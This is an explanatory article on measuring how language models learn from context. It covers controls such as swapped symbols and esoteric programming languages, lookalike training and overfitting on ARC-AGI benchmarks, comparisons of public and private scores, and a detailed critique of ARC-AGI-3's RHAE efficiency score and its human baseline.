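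P(s) = (total weight of programs that fit the examples and output s) ÷ (total weight of programs that fit the examples)

Suppose three programs, with 3, 4 and 5 instructions, fit the examples so far. In the simplest weighting, each extra instruction halves the weight, so the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The shortest program predicts 01 and the other two predict 10. The ideal learner gives 01 a probability of 4/7, or 57%, and 10 the remaining 43%. If the next example contradicts the shortest program, the probability of 10 rises to 100%. A model that was certain of 01 before that example was overconfident, even if its guess was right.

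Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model configurations, from small open models to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, with up to eight examples per task. The ideal learner was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. The models averaged 62% after eight, though the best reached 92%. On the tasks it solved, a typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal learner.

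The models also lost answers they had already got right. Over the whole experiment, extra examples turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times, about one loss for every two gains. The ideal learner had one loss for every nine gains and recovered from every loss. Of the tasks that a model solved at some point, 24% ended with a wrong answer.

Many of the errors look like copying. In 41% of them, the model repeated an output from one of the examples, and this share rose to 70% after eight examples.

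F-ICL includes another control that other tests could easily adopt. Every task has a twin with the 0s and 1s swapped. A learner that works out the rule and has no preference between the symbols should solve both twins or neither. The correlation between a model's success on a task and on its twin was only 0.29, and the typical model gave the matching answer in about half of the pairs.

The headline result compares probabilities instead of answers. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal learner than a predictor that presses keys at random. GPT-5.6 Sol was among them, although it answered 86% of the questions correctly. This is weaker evidence of poor learning than it may seem, for two reasons:

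- The prompt told the models that a fixed program had produced the data, but not which language it used or how the prior weighted programs. A model with different assumptions about programs will be far from this ideal even if it updates perfectly. Ozelim and Zenil make this point themselves and call for a test in which models receive the full description.
- The researchers selected the tasks to balance their length and difficulty, so the ideal learner's prior no longer matched them. In the part of the test where models continue a string, 39 of 80 runs predicted the real continuation better than the ideal learner did. Most of the distance there came from predictions about where the string ends.

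The error counts deserve more weight because they do not depend on the models' probabilities, but they aren't conclusive either. A perfect learner with a different prior might need more examples, and it could rightly abandon a correct answer while a rival rule still fitted the data. Frequent copying is harder to explain by a different prior.

Ozelim and Zenil also show how easily a control can go wrong. With the same weights and prompts, a model from the Gemma 4 family scored 47% on their own machines and 18% through Google's interface. If a tester had run the condition with examples in one setup and the condition without examples in the other, this difference would have looked like learning or hidden it, depending on which condition ran where.

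### From reading about a language to using it

A tester can also separate old knowledge from new by keeping the problems fixed and changing only the programming language in which the model must write the solution. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asks for solutions to 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions, and Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Public code in these languages is at least 340 times scarcer than public Python code.

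According to the conference abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, leading models score 85–95% on standard coding benchmarks and 0–11% on these languages. The standard benchmarks contain different problems, so a better comparison is the same 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, on which the top models scored 100%. The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

Adding three solved programs to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). According to the abstract, in-context learning mainly activates what a model learned in training. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the prompt without examples already contained the full documentation of the language. The result shows that three easy programs add little to that documentation. Also, no model solved anything beyond the easiest quarter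 of the problems, and a small benefit is hard to detect when almost every score is zero.

Feedback helped more. GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 rose from 2.5% to 11.2% when it could see its program's output and revise the program up to five times. OpenAI's Codex had the best early result for a coding agent on the EsoLang-Bench website, with 13.8% on Brainfuck.

Later scores were much higher. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace in which they could edit files and run code without limit. Each model worked through the 80 problems in order and could submit up to three solutions to each. The researchers left out one of the five languages because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. On Whitespace, GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%.

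On the two languages that are hardest to write by hand, the best agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code. In one case, Opus 4.6 submitted a Brainfuck program it had written directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29 out of 80. That is still 36%, compared with 2.5% from the documentation alone, so generators account for only part of the improvement.

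The improvement also doesn't measure learning alone. The agents could run code, try again, keep files between problems, and use a language they knew well. All of this changed at once, so the two experiments can't separate the effects. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the models, since Brainfuck alone has about 2,000 public code repositories. Some of what looks like learning may be old knowledge that became usable once a model could check its work.

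Other models gained much less from the same workspace. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, and most of its successes were in Whitespace. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Haiku stayed near zero no matter how many times it could run its code, while Opus improved when it was allowed more runs.

Another experiment compared two ways of passing on what the best agents had found. With written advice to build a generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when given a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions. Sonnet could evidently use the method once it had the parts, but it couldn't build them from a description. So a context can contain the right idea in a form that a model can't use to perform better.

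### Why play can give a different answer

These experiments show that language models do learn from their context, though unevenly and often inefficiently. Examples can do more than activate old knowledge. De Wynter's models improved even when the instruction was nonsense and the examples were the only source of the task, and GPT-5.1 solved CL-bench tasks that it almost never solved without the documents. But success on one task is weak evidence of success on similar tasks, and some of what examples add is only format or something to copy. A tester therefore has to run the controls on the task in question, with the current model.

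Nearly all of this evidence comes from passive tests, in which someone else chose the examples. A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game chooses its own, which can make learning much faster. In the example with three programs, an active learner can pick an input on which the programs disagree and rule out at least one of them in a single step, while a passive learner has to wait for such an input. Acting also reveals mistakes immediately, as it did for the agents that could run their code.

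But an active learner has to choose useful experiments and keep the results. A model that explores badly may gather less evidence in a hundred moves than it would get from ten examples chosen by a teacher. Poor exploration seems to be a real limit, because unlimited chances to experiment hardly helped Haiku on the hardest languages. Passive tests may therefore underrate models that experiment well and overrate those that don't.

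The same controls can be adapted for games. Suppose M reaches level 4 of a game after playing the first three levels:

- To see what the earlier levels taught it, the tester can start another run of M directly on level 4, with no record of the others, and compare the number of actions.
- To see whether the content of the record matters, the tester can give M a record of the same length in which the effects of the keys are mixed up. As with shuffled answers, a false record may mislead M, so a record from an unrelated game makes a useful second comparison.
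- To see whether M gains from choosing its own experiments, the tester can give it another player's record of the first three levels. If M then does as well as it did with its own, its choice of moves gave it no advantage over watching.

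## Choosing tasks that nobody prepared for

Removing or scrambling the context doesn't show whether a model learns the task from it or only uses it to recognise a kind of task it has practised, because the model fails without the context in either case.

The usual safeguard is to keep the test items secret. When ARC Prize announced its programme for verifying scores, it explained that it tests on hidden tasks so that scores reflect generalisation and not overfitting, which means learning details of the public tasks that don't carry over to new ones. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on tasks so similar to the hidden ones that little about them is new.

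### How lookalike training works

Lookalike training means training on large numbers of generated tasks that resemble a benchmark's tasks. For grid puzzles, the cycle that *ARC-AGI-3* describes could work like this:

1. The developer has a model write new puzzles in the style of the public ones. If a public puzzle recolours the largest shape, a new one might recolour the smallest, or move the largest to the edge.
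2. A model attempts each puzzle many times and writes out its reasoning.
3. Software compares each answer with the correct grid and discards the wrong attempts.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model can solve harder puzzles, so the developer repeats the cycle with rules that the last round missed.

Developers can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing any of them. Suppose every rule in a benchmark chains three operations from a stock of 50, such as "rotate", "crop" and "fill the holes", which makes 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible rules. A public set of 400 handmade puzzles covers at most 0.3% of them, so a model trained only on that set would usually have to work out a new combination. A million randomly generated puzzles would cover each rule eight times on average and miss only about one in 3,000. The hidden puzzles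 would still contain new grids, but the model would have practised almost all of their rules. It would only have to identify the right rule, which is much easier than working out a new one.

Real puzzles don't come from such a neat set, and outsiders don't know how densely any developer's practice tasks cover them. But the method needs only hidden tasks that resemble the public ones and answers that software can check. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 provide both. Progress in AI has also made the method more effective. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that reason before answering can handle tasks further from their training than earlier models could, so the practice tasks don't have to match the hidden ones as closely.

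### Evidence from the grid puzzles

When ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 in December 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 puzzles. The model scored 76% and 88% on the semi-private puzzles. It scored slightly higher on the public evaluation puzzles, at 82.8% and 91.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

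OpenAI broke no rule by training on puzzles from the training set, and 300 puzzles are too few to cover the possible tasks densely. The training still makes the result harder to interpret, because ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without it. OpenAI later released a different model under the same name. That model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and no higher than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. We can't attribute the fall from 76% to 53% to the lack of training on these puzzles, because the two models also differed in other ways.

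Competition entries show what deliberate preparation can achieve. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024, test-time training raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private set to 53.5%. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, with 24%. The team trained a model with four billion weights on large numbers of synthetic puzzles it had generated, then used test-time training. These entrants openly built systems for one kind of puzzle, so their scores are poor evidence of developer-aware generalisation.

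A system can solve some ARC puzzles without practising on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a small network (76,000 weights) that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Such a result gives a rough lower bound on what a system can do without training on similar puzzles, although CompressARC's designers still chose a network suited to grids.

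The most discussed evidence that a commercial model was trained on benchmark material is a few words in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, and ARC Prize sent the model only the numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC's own display uses for those numbers. Randomly assigning these two colours to two of the ten numbers would get both right one time in 90. Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC material, and the model recognised the format.

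We can't tell from the colour code how that material got into the model's training data. ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the code from software or discussions on the web. Google may have trained it on millions of similar puzzles or on none. Chollet and colleagues believe this kind of overfitting is happening on both grid benchmarks, but they say they can't determine whether it is intentional or measure how much it helps.

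A tester could learn more by renumbering the colours, much as the F-ICL benchmark swaps 0s and 1s. If accuracy fell, the model must have relied partly on the usual numbering. If accuracy didn't fall, the model might still have practised the rules, which renumbering doesn't change.

### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting by what the developer prepared for.

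Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds or adjusts a system using knowledge of particular games and then tests it on those games. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Adjusting a harness on the public games also counts.

Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on similar games or by writing strategies for such games into its harness. This preparation also raises scores on games that nobody involved has seen.

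A hidden test set therefore exposes task-specific overfitting but can completely miss domain-specific overfitting, which can only be detected with tasks outside the domain. The three ARC benchmarks allow a crude version of this test. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%.

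Heavy practice on grid puzzles would produce this pattern, but it isn't the only possible cause. The games require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles don't, and a harness can keep a capable model from remembering what it learned. We can safely conclude only that these models' skill at the puzzles carries over poorly to the games. The strongest models no longer show the pattern. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%.

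### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the competition. That is more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers many examples to imitate. ARC-AGI-3's designers also intended the private games to differ in kind from the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap.

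This seems to have made the public games less useful for tuning. ARC Prize reports in its account of the first prizes in the 2026 competition that one winner found local checks on public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from every other game in the collection. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Suppose the separate solutions take 300 lines each. The pair fails if a single program of 300 lines or fewer solves both games.

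This test is very lenient. In the example, a pair fails only if solving the second game requires no extra code. If the solutions were 200 and 400 lines long, the pair would fail only if a joint program fit in 300 lines, which is impossible if the shortest solution to the second game alone is 400 lines. In practice the test can catch more than this, because programmers rarely find the shortest solution, but it mainly detects near-duplicates. Two games could share a third of their solution and easily pass. If many games share that third, practice on some of them would help with the rest.

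ARC Prize also checked that players can't win by luck. It required that a player choosing moves at random beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It also ran a million random moves to confirm that random play couldn't beat any level after the tutorial. Tutorials are evidently exempt from the limit, since a random player beats the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

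But a simple search may still complete a level that random play can't. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those more often. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as an informed search that relied on reaching a winning combination by chance. Ruling out random play is therefore not enough to show that a player understood the game, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions.

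None of these measures stops a developer from generating lookalike games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the release of an open-source game engine that runs more than 2,000 frames per second on a user's own machine. The engine is useful for research, but developers can also use it to build games quickly and check automatically whether a model has won. If the private games were more varied, a developer would need more lookalikes, but the method would still be possible.

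ARC Prize therefore also relies on choosing whom to test. It wants its official leaderboard to cover systems that nobody specially prepared for the benchmark, and it requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month from their interface. It reasons that companies with many paying customers are under pressure to build models that work generally. Revenue is indirect evidence at best, because a company can build a generally useful model and also train it on lookalike games. ARC Prize doesn't say in its report on GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI did this. Without that information, Astra's score of 99.9% shows that the model can solve games it hadn't seen, but can't establish developer-aware generalisation.

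### Comparing public and private scores

If a system has overfitted to the public tasks, it should do unusually well on them compared with the hidden ones. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* uses this to check open-source systems that people submit for verification. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are close enough, with a different tolerance for each benchmark:

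| Benchmark | Tolerance | Set that ARC Prize expects to be easier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Neither, or only slightly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private |

The program that replays human moves would fail this check by a wide margin. A system trained on tasks similar to those in both sets would pass, because the training would raise both scores. Similar scores are therefore evidence only against task-specific overfitting.

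The tolerances also have to allow for chance. If we treat the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 as random draws, a system that can solve half of such tasks will typically score four or five points above or below 50%. An honest result could then fail a check with a tolerance of three points, unless ARC Prize has matched the two sets very closely. For ARC-AGI-3, 15 points is a reasonable allowance for sets of 25 and 55 games, but it makes the check useless for weak systems, because a system that scores 14% on the public games and zero on the others would still pass.

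ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time. Testing a commercial model sends the semi-private tasks through the provider's interface, so they could leak despite agreements that forbid providers from keeping the data. According to ARC Prize, a narrowing gap can indicate a leak. But the gap also narrows when a model approaches 100% on both sets, as the best models now do on all three benchmarks.

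### Which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder?

For ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear whether scores should be higher on the public or the private games. The April 2026 paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI, and early results fit that description. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the difference to the public games being designed to be easier. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

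Yet by November, the testing policy described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize gives no reason there and does not appear to have explained the reversal elsewhere. According to the changelog, ARC Prize updated 15 of the 25 public games on 14 April and relaxed the human baseline used for scoring the same day. These changes can't easily explain the reversal, because they came before the April paper and the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

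The policy may contain a mistake, or which set is harder may depend on how strong the system is. Suppose the public set has ten easy games, ten medium ones and five very hard ones, while all the semi-private games are medium. A weak system that wins only the easy games would score 40% on the public set and zero on the semi-private set. A strong system that loses only the very hard games would score 80% and 100%. The public set would look easier in the spring, when models were weak, and harder by the autumn.

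The public games vary widely in difficulty for people. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The same figure for the semi-private games would show whether people find them harder, but ARC Prize has published individual results only for the public games. Stanford's AIMS Lab notes in its entry on *ARC-AGI-3* that results for the private sets are available only as totals.

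The uncertainty affects what a gap between the scores means, but not which submissions pass, because ARC Prize's check ignores which score is higher. Suppose a system scores 70% on the public games and 80% on the semi-private ones. This is expected if the semi-private games are easier, but if they are harder, the system did better than it should have and the games may have leaked. The system passes the check either way. A narrowing gap is just as ambiguous, because the lead in public scores could shrink and then reverse as models improve, even without a leak.

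ARC Prize could resolve much of this by publishing human completion rates for the semi-private games as a group, without revealing how any of them works. But because ARC Prize made the private games different in kind, a system might still do worse on them either because it had overfitted to the public games or because it had never met such mechanics, and comparing scores between the sets wouldn't show which.

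A benchmark designer could separate these causes by dividing the hidden tasks into two groups that people find equally difficult, one that resembles the public tasks and one that uses different mechanics. A system that does well on the public tasks but badly on the similar hidden ones has probably overfitted to specific tasks. If a system does well on both but badly on the tasks with different mechanics, its ability is limited to the domain it was prepared for.

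## Scoring how efficiently a system learns

Even when nobody has prepared for a game, recording only whether a system finishes it reveals little about learning. A system that works out the rules in ten moves gets the same pass as one that finds the exit by chance after ten thousand. To tell them apart, the tester has to count the attempts, actions or computation each system used.

### What final success leaves out

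In the 2025 preview competition, a count of finished levels would have favoured entries that hardly planned at all. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives these figures for five of them:

| Entry | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
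| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The first three used guided forms of random search. They finished the most levels but took between 8,000 and 23,000 actions per level. ARC Prize divides a player's actions into exploration, to find out how the game works, and execution, to carry out a strategy. With enough actions, a random searcher can finish a level without a strategy.

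Tomas Engine, which relied on a language model and often crashed, finished one level but outscored an entry that finished twelve. That ranking isn't convincing, because the level must have been the opening level of a game, and finishing one easy level is weak evidence of learning. A useful score has to reflect both how far a system gets and how efficiently it gets there.

### Improvement over repeated attempts

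A learning curve plots performance against practice. Scoring systems only by their improvement along this curve favors those that start badly. Suppose system A takes 400, 100 and 50 actions on three attempts at the same game, while system B takes 50, 48 and 47. A improved by 88% and B by only 6%, but B had learned almost everything by the end of its first attempt.

Scores on later attempts also reflect both learning the rules and remembering the route. In the preview, persistent human players practised until they had found the shortest path through a game, so ARC Prize compares only first runs. A further complication is that a frozen model can improve between attempts only if the harness carries information from one to the next.

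Extra attempts can raise a score even when nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran each public game with one model, reran every game that scored below 80 with another model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The human testers did not get a second attempt. If a system scores 50 or 100 on a game with equal probability, its average is 75, but under this rule it would average 87.5 without having learned anything more.

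A curve drawn within the first attempt avoids most of these problems. ARC Prize plots the level a player has reached against the number of actions used so far, a method inspired by work from cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's lab. A long flat stretch means the player is exploring or stuck. In the game vc33, for instance, StochasticGoose clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what it could click.

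These curves are useful for diagnosis but hard to compare across games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so even a player who has mastered the game will appear to slow down. Dividing the player's action count on each level by the number of actions people need corrects for this.

### How RHAE works

ARC-AGI-3 makes that correction in its official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

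1. For each level the system finishes, divide the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and square the result. A level can score at most 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero.
2. Average the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
3. Cap the game score at the weighted share of levels that the system finished.
4. Take the mean over all games.

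Suppose a game has *n* levels and the system finishes the first *k*. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the system's number of actions, then

level score S = min( 1.15, (h ÷ a)² )

game score = min( (1 + … + k) ÷ (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) ÷ (1 + … + n) )

The idea comes from a measure in robot navigation, Success weighted by Path Length, which gives a robot more credit for reaching its goal by a shorter route.

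Here is an invented game with five levels. The system finishes four of them and fails the last.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.17 |

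The game score is 5.17 ÷ 15, or 34.5%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here. A plain count of levels would have given the system 80%.

If the system finished level 5 in 80 actions, twice the human number, its game score would rise to 42.8%. If it instead still failed level 5 but matched the human count of 30 actions on level 4, its score would rise to 54.5%. Under RHAE, a system can therefore gain more from using fewer actions on a level it already finishes than from finishing a harder level slowly.

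The limit of 1.15 lets a system make up for a weak level with strong ones. If the system earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of the same game, it needs only 3.5 of the 5 weighted points on the last level to reach 100%, and it would get them with 47 actions against a baseline of 40. ARC Prize has written that a score of 100% means an AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level. That was true under the original limit of 1.00, but it isn't strictly true now.

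The cap on the game score stops extra credit from making up for levels the system never finished. Without the cap, four levels scored at 1.15 each would give 76.7% instead of 66.7%.

### An inconsistency in the published formula

The April 2026 paper gives a different formula for the level score, min(1.15, h ÷ a)², which applies the limit before squaring. The maximum would then be 1.15², or about 132%, but the paper's text gives it as 115%.

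The text is right. The current documentation gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* records that the cap in the scoring software rose from 100% to 115% on 14 April. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scorer, also applies the limit after squaring.

The difference affects only levels where a system is more than about 7% more efficient than the baseline (1.072² is roughly 1.15), but it can matter for strong systems. Under the paper's formula, a system with the maximum score on four levels could take 67 actions on the last level, instead of 47, and still score 100%.

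The paper also sets *n* at 5, although it requires every game to have at least six levels. The public games have between six and ten. In a six-level game, the first level counts for 1/21 (4.8%) of the score and the last for 28.6%. In a ten-level game, they count for 1.8% and 18.2%. A system that finished only the first level of every public game, at human efficiency, would therefore score between 1.8% and 4.8%.

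### Where the human baseline comes from

The foundation built its baseline by testing members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could attempt each game only once and received no instructions. Testers prompted people to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed.

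The paper reports exactly ten testers per game, but the published records for the public games show between 10 and 54. ARC Prize's account of those records also puts the number of participants at 458 and doesn't explain the difference. Neither discrepancy changes the scoring rule. The study also excluded anyone who gave up within 30 actions, which matters more because it somewhat inflates the human completion rates.

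The foundation ranks everyone who finished a level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline for that level. When the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the third-lowest count becomes the baseline. Because different people can set the baseline on different levels, a score of 100% may not match any one person's performance.

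The payments also affected what the baseline measures. People earned more by finishing more games in 90 minutes, so they had a reason to save time but not actions. Clicking around made sense whenever it was faster than thinking. Some participants restarted levels to find a more efficient solution, but the baseline is probably still easier to beat than if the foundation had paid people for using few actions.

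### Why people "solve 100%" but average 48%

*ARC-AGI-3* states in its abstract that humans can solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. In July, OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Both human figures can be right, because the first is the share of games that humans can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

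The 100% is a percentage of games, and the foundation kept only games that at least two testers had finished, so the result was guaranteed in advance. The two-tester condition isn't very strict. If each of ten testers has a 20% chance of finishing a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them will finish it.

The 48% is an average of individual scores, so it includes everyone who got stuck. Suppose ten people play a five-level game. Two finish it and the other eight finish three levels, and everyone uses exactly the baseline number of actions on each level they finish. The eight score 40% each, because levels 1 to 3 are worth 6 of the 15 points. The average for all ten is then 52%, even though the game still counts as one that humans can solve.

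The published records make OpenAI's estimate plausible. Five public games had exactly ten players each, and the records list how many levels each player finished. If they had all played at baseline efficiency, their average score would have been about 67%. These five games were easier than most, with 56% of attempts (28 of 50) ending in completion, compared with 42% across all the public games. Many players also used more actions than the baseline, which lowers the average further.

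The average score of 48% partly reflects how long people were willing to persist, so the average person might be able to do better. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within about six minutes, long before the time limit, and people could leave a difficult game to try to earn $5 from an easier one.

In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user makes a harsher criticism, calling the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get the result they wanted. The post also estimates, from the charts in the paper, that the average person scores between 40% and 80%. The criticism of the comparison is fair, because a result from the best people in a small panel shouldn't be compared with an average score for models. But replacing 100% with 48% would still have left people far ahead in March, so the choice of measures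 exaggerated a gap that already existed.

By November, the comparison had reversed. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on the semi-private games. At that level, RHAE can barely distinguish between systems. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions, which can differ between two runs with the same RHAE.

### The squared penalty

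Squaring makes inefficiency much more expensive:

| Actions compared with the baseline | Level score without squaring | Level score with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91% | 83% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies this by arguing that half credit is too generous for a player who needs twice as many actions as a person. The designers wanted the score to separate systems close to human efficiency from those well below it.

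The drawback is that low scores become hard to interpret. Suppose system X finishes every level of a six-level game but always takes five times as many actions as a human. It scores 4%. System Y plays the first level as well as a person but learns nothing after that, and it scores 4.8%. Y scores higher even though X has worked out the whole game and Y almost none of it. momom2 makes a similar point when arguing that the measure is most informative near human performance.

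In practice, strong models may produce few cases like X. ARC Prize expected AI systems to use far more actions than people to finish games, but it found that once a leading model has learned a game, it generally plays within the human range. The squared penalty then affects few levels, and the score depends mostly on how many levels the model finishes. The penalty still matters for weaker systems, and a tester can make their scores much clearer by publishing the share of levels finished alongside RHAE.

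### The median baseline

Until April, the baseline was the second-best human count on each level. ARC Prize changed it because a lucky early choice could decide who set the baseline. On at least one level, players couldn't know the shortest route at the start, and a wrong first choice ruled it out however well they played afterwards.

Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions. Under the old rule the baseline was 22, and a system that took 30 actions scored 54%. The baseline is now the median, 30, so the same play scores 100%. The median better describes a typical successful player, and a single unusual run affects it much less.

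The rule for setting the human standard is less reliable on later levels, because few people reach them. Only two of the twelve people who played the public game sp80 finished its sixth and last level. The rule takes the slower of the two, so one person sets the standard for a level that counts for 28.6% of the game score. A system that took 90 actions would get full credit for the level if that person also took 90, but only 44% if the person took 60, which would lower its game score by 16 points. More players would help, and whoever runs the test could also publish a range for each score by recalculating it with different samples of players.

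The median also excludes everyone who failed, so it describes nearly the whole panel on an easy level but only the people who completed it on a hard one. The standard therefore shifts towards stronger players on the levels that count most. The designers could hardly avoid this, since there is no median over all the players when most of them never finish.

### The cut-off at five times the human count

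In the April design, a run ends if the system uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* gives cost as the reason, since a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that the limit has a negligible effect on scores, because a level that takes more than five times the human count can earn at most 4% of its credit.

That is true of the level itself, but the cut-off also affects later levels, because a system that runs out of actions on level 1 never reaches level 2. Suppose a system needs 60 actions on the first level of a five-level game, against a baseline of 10, and then plays the other four levels as well as a person. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off, but the cut-off stops it after 50 actions, so it scores zero.

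Players also have to find out what the controls do on the opening level, where the human baseline can be very low. If a person needs four actions, the system gets a budget of 20. This leaves little room for a system that explores slowly but would then play well. No published figure shows how often this happens. A budget for the whole game would limit the cost just as well, and would let a slow starter use more actions early and fewer later.

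Without the cut-off, RHAE would penalize early exploration only lightly. In the same example, the system loses only 6.5 points for taking six times the human number of actions on level 1, because that level has little weight. Most of the score measures whether the system can reuse and extend what it learned.

### Trading computation for exploration

RHAE counts only moves in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. There is a good case for this rule, because the action count is meant to measure how much experience a player needs, and the human testers' thinking wasn't counted either. Outside games, experiments can also be slower, more expensive or more dangerous than thinking.

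But the rule lets a system use computation in place of moves. Suppose a person has worked out the rules of a block-pushing level and tries several routes on the board, taking 60 actions. A system with the same knowledge copies the board into a program, searches 100,000 positions, and enters a solution of 40 moves. The system scores the maximum of 1.15 and the person scores 1.00, although the system only planned better and didn't learn more from the game.

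*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 took 65 actions on one level when it could search in a program of the game, and 233 when it could not. In the run without search, the agent's program already matched all 252 moves recorded before that level, so much of the difference came from planning. Under the squared rule, the shorter run would earn about 13 times as much credit before the limit of 1.15 is applied.

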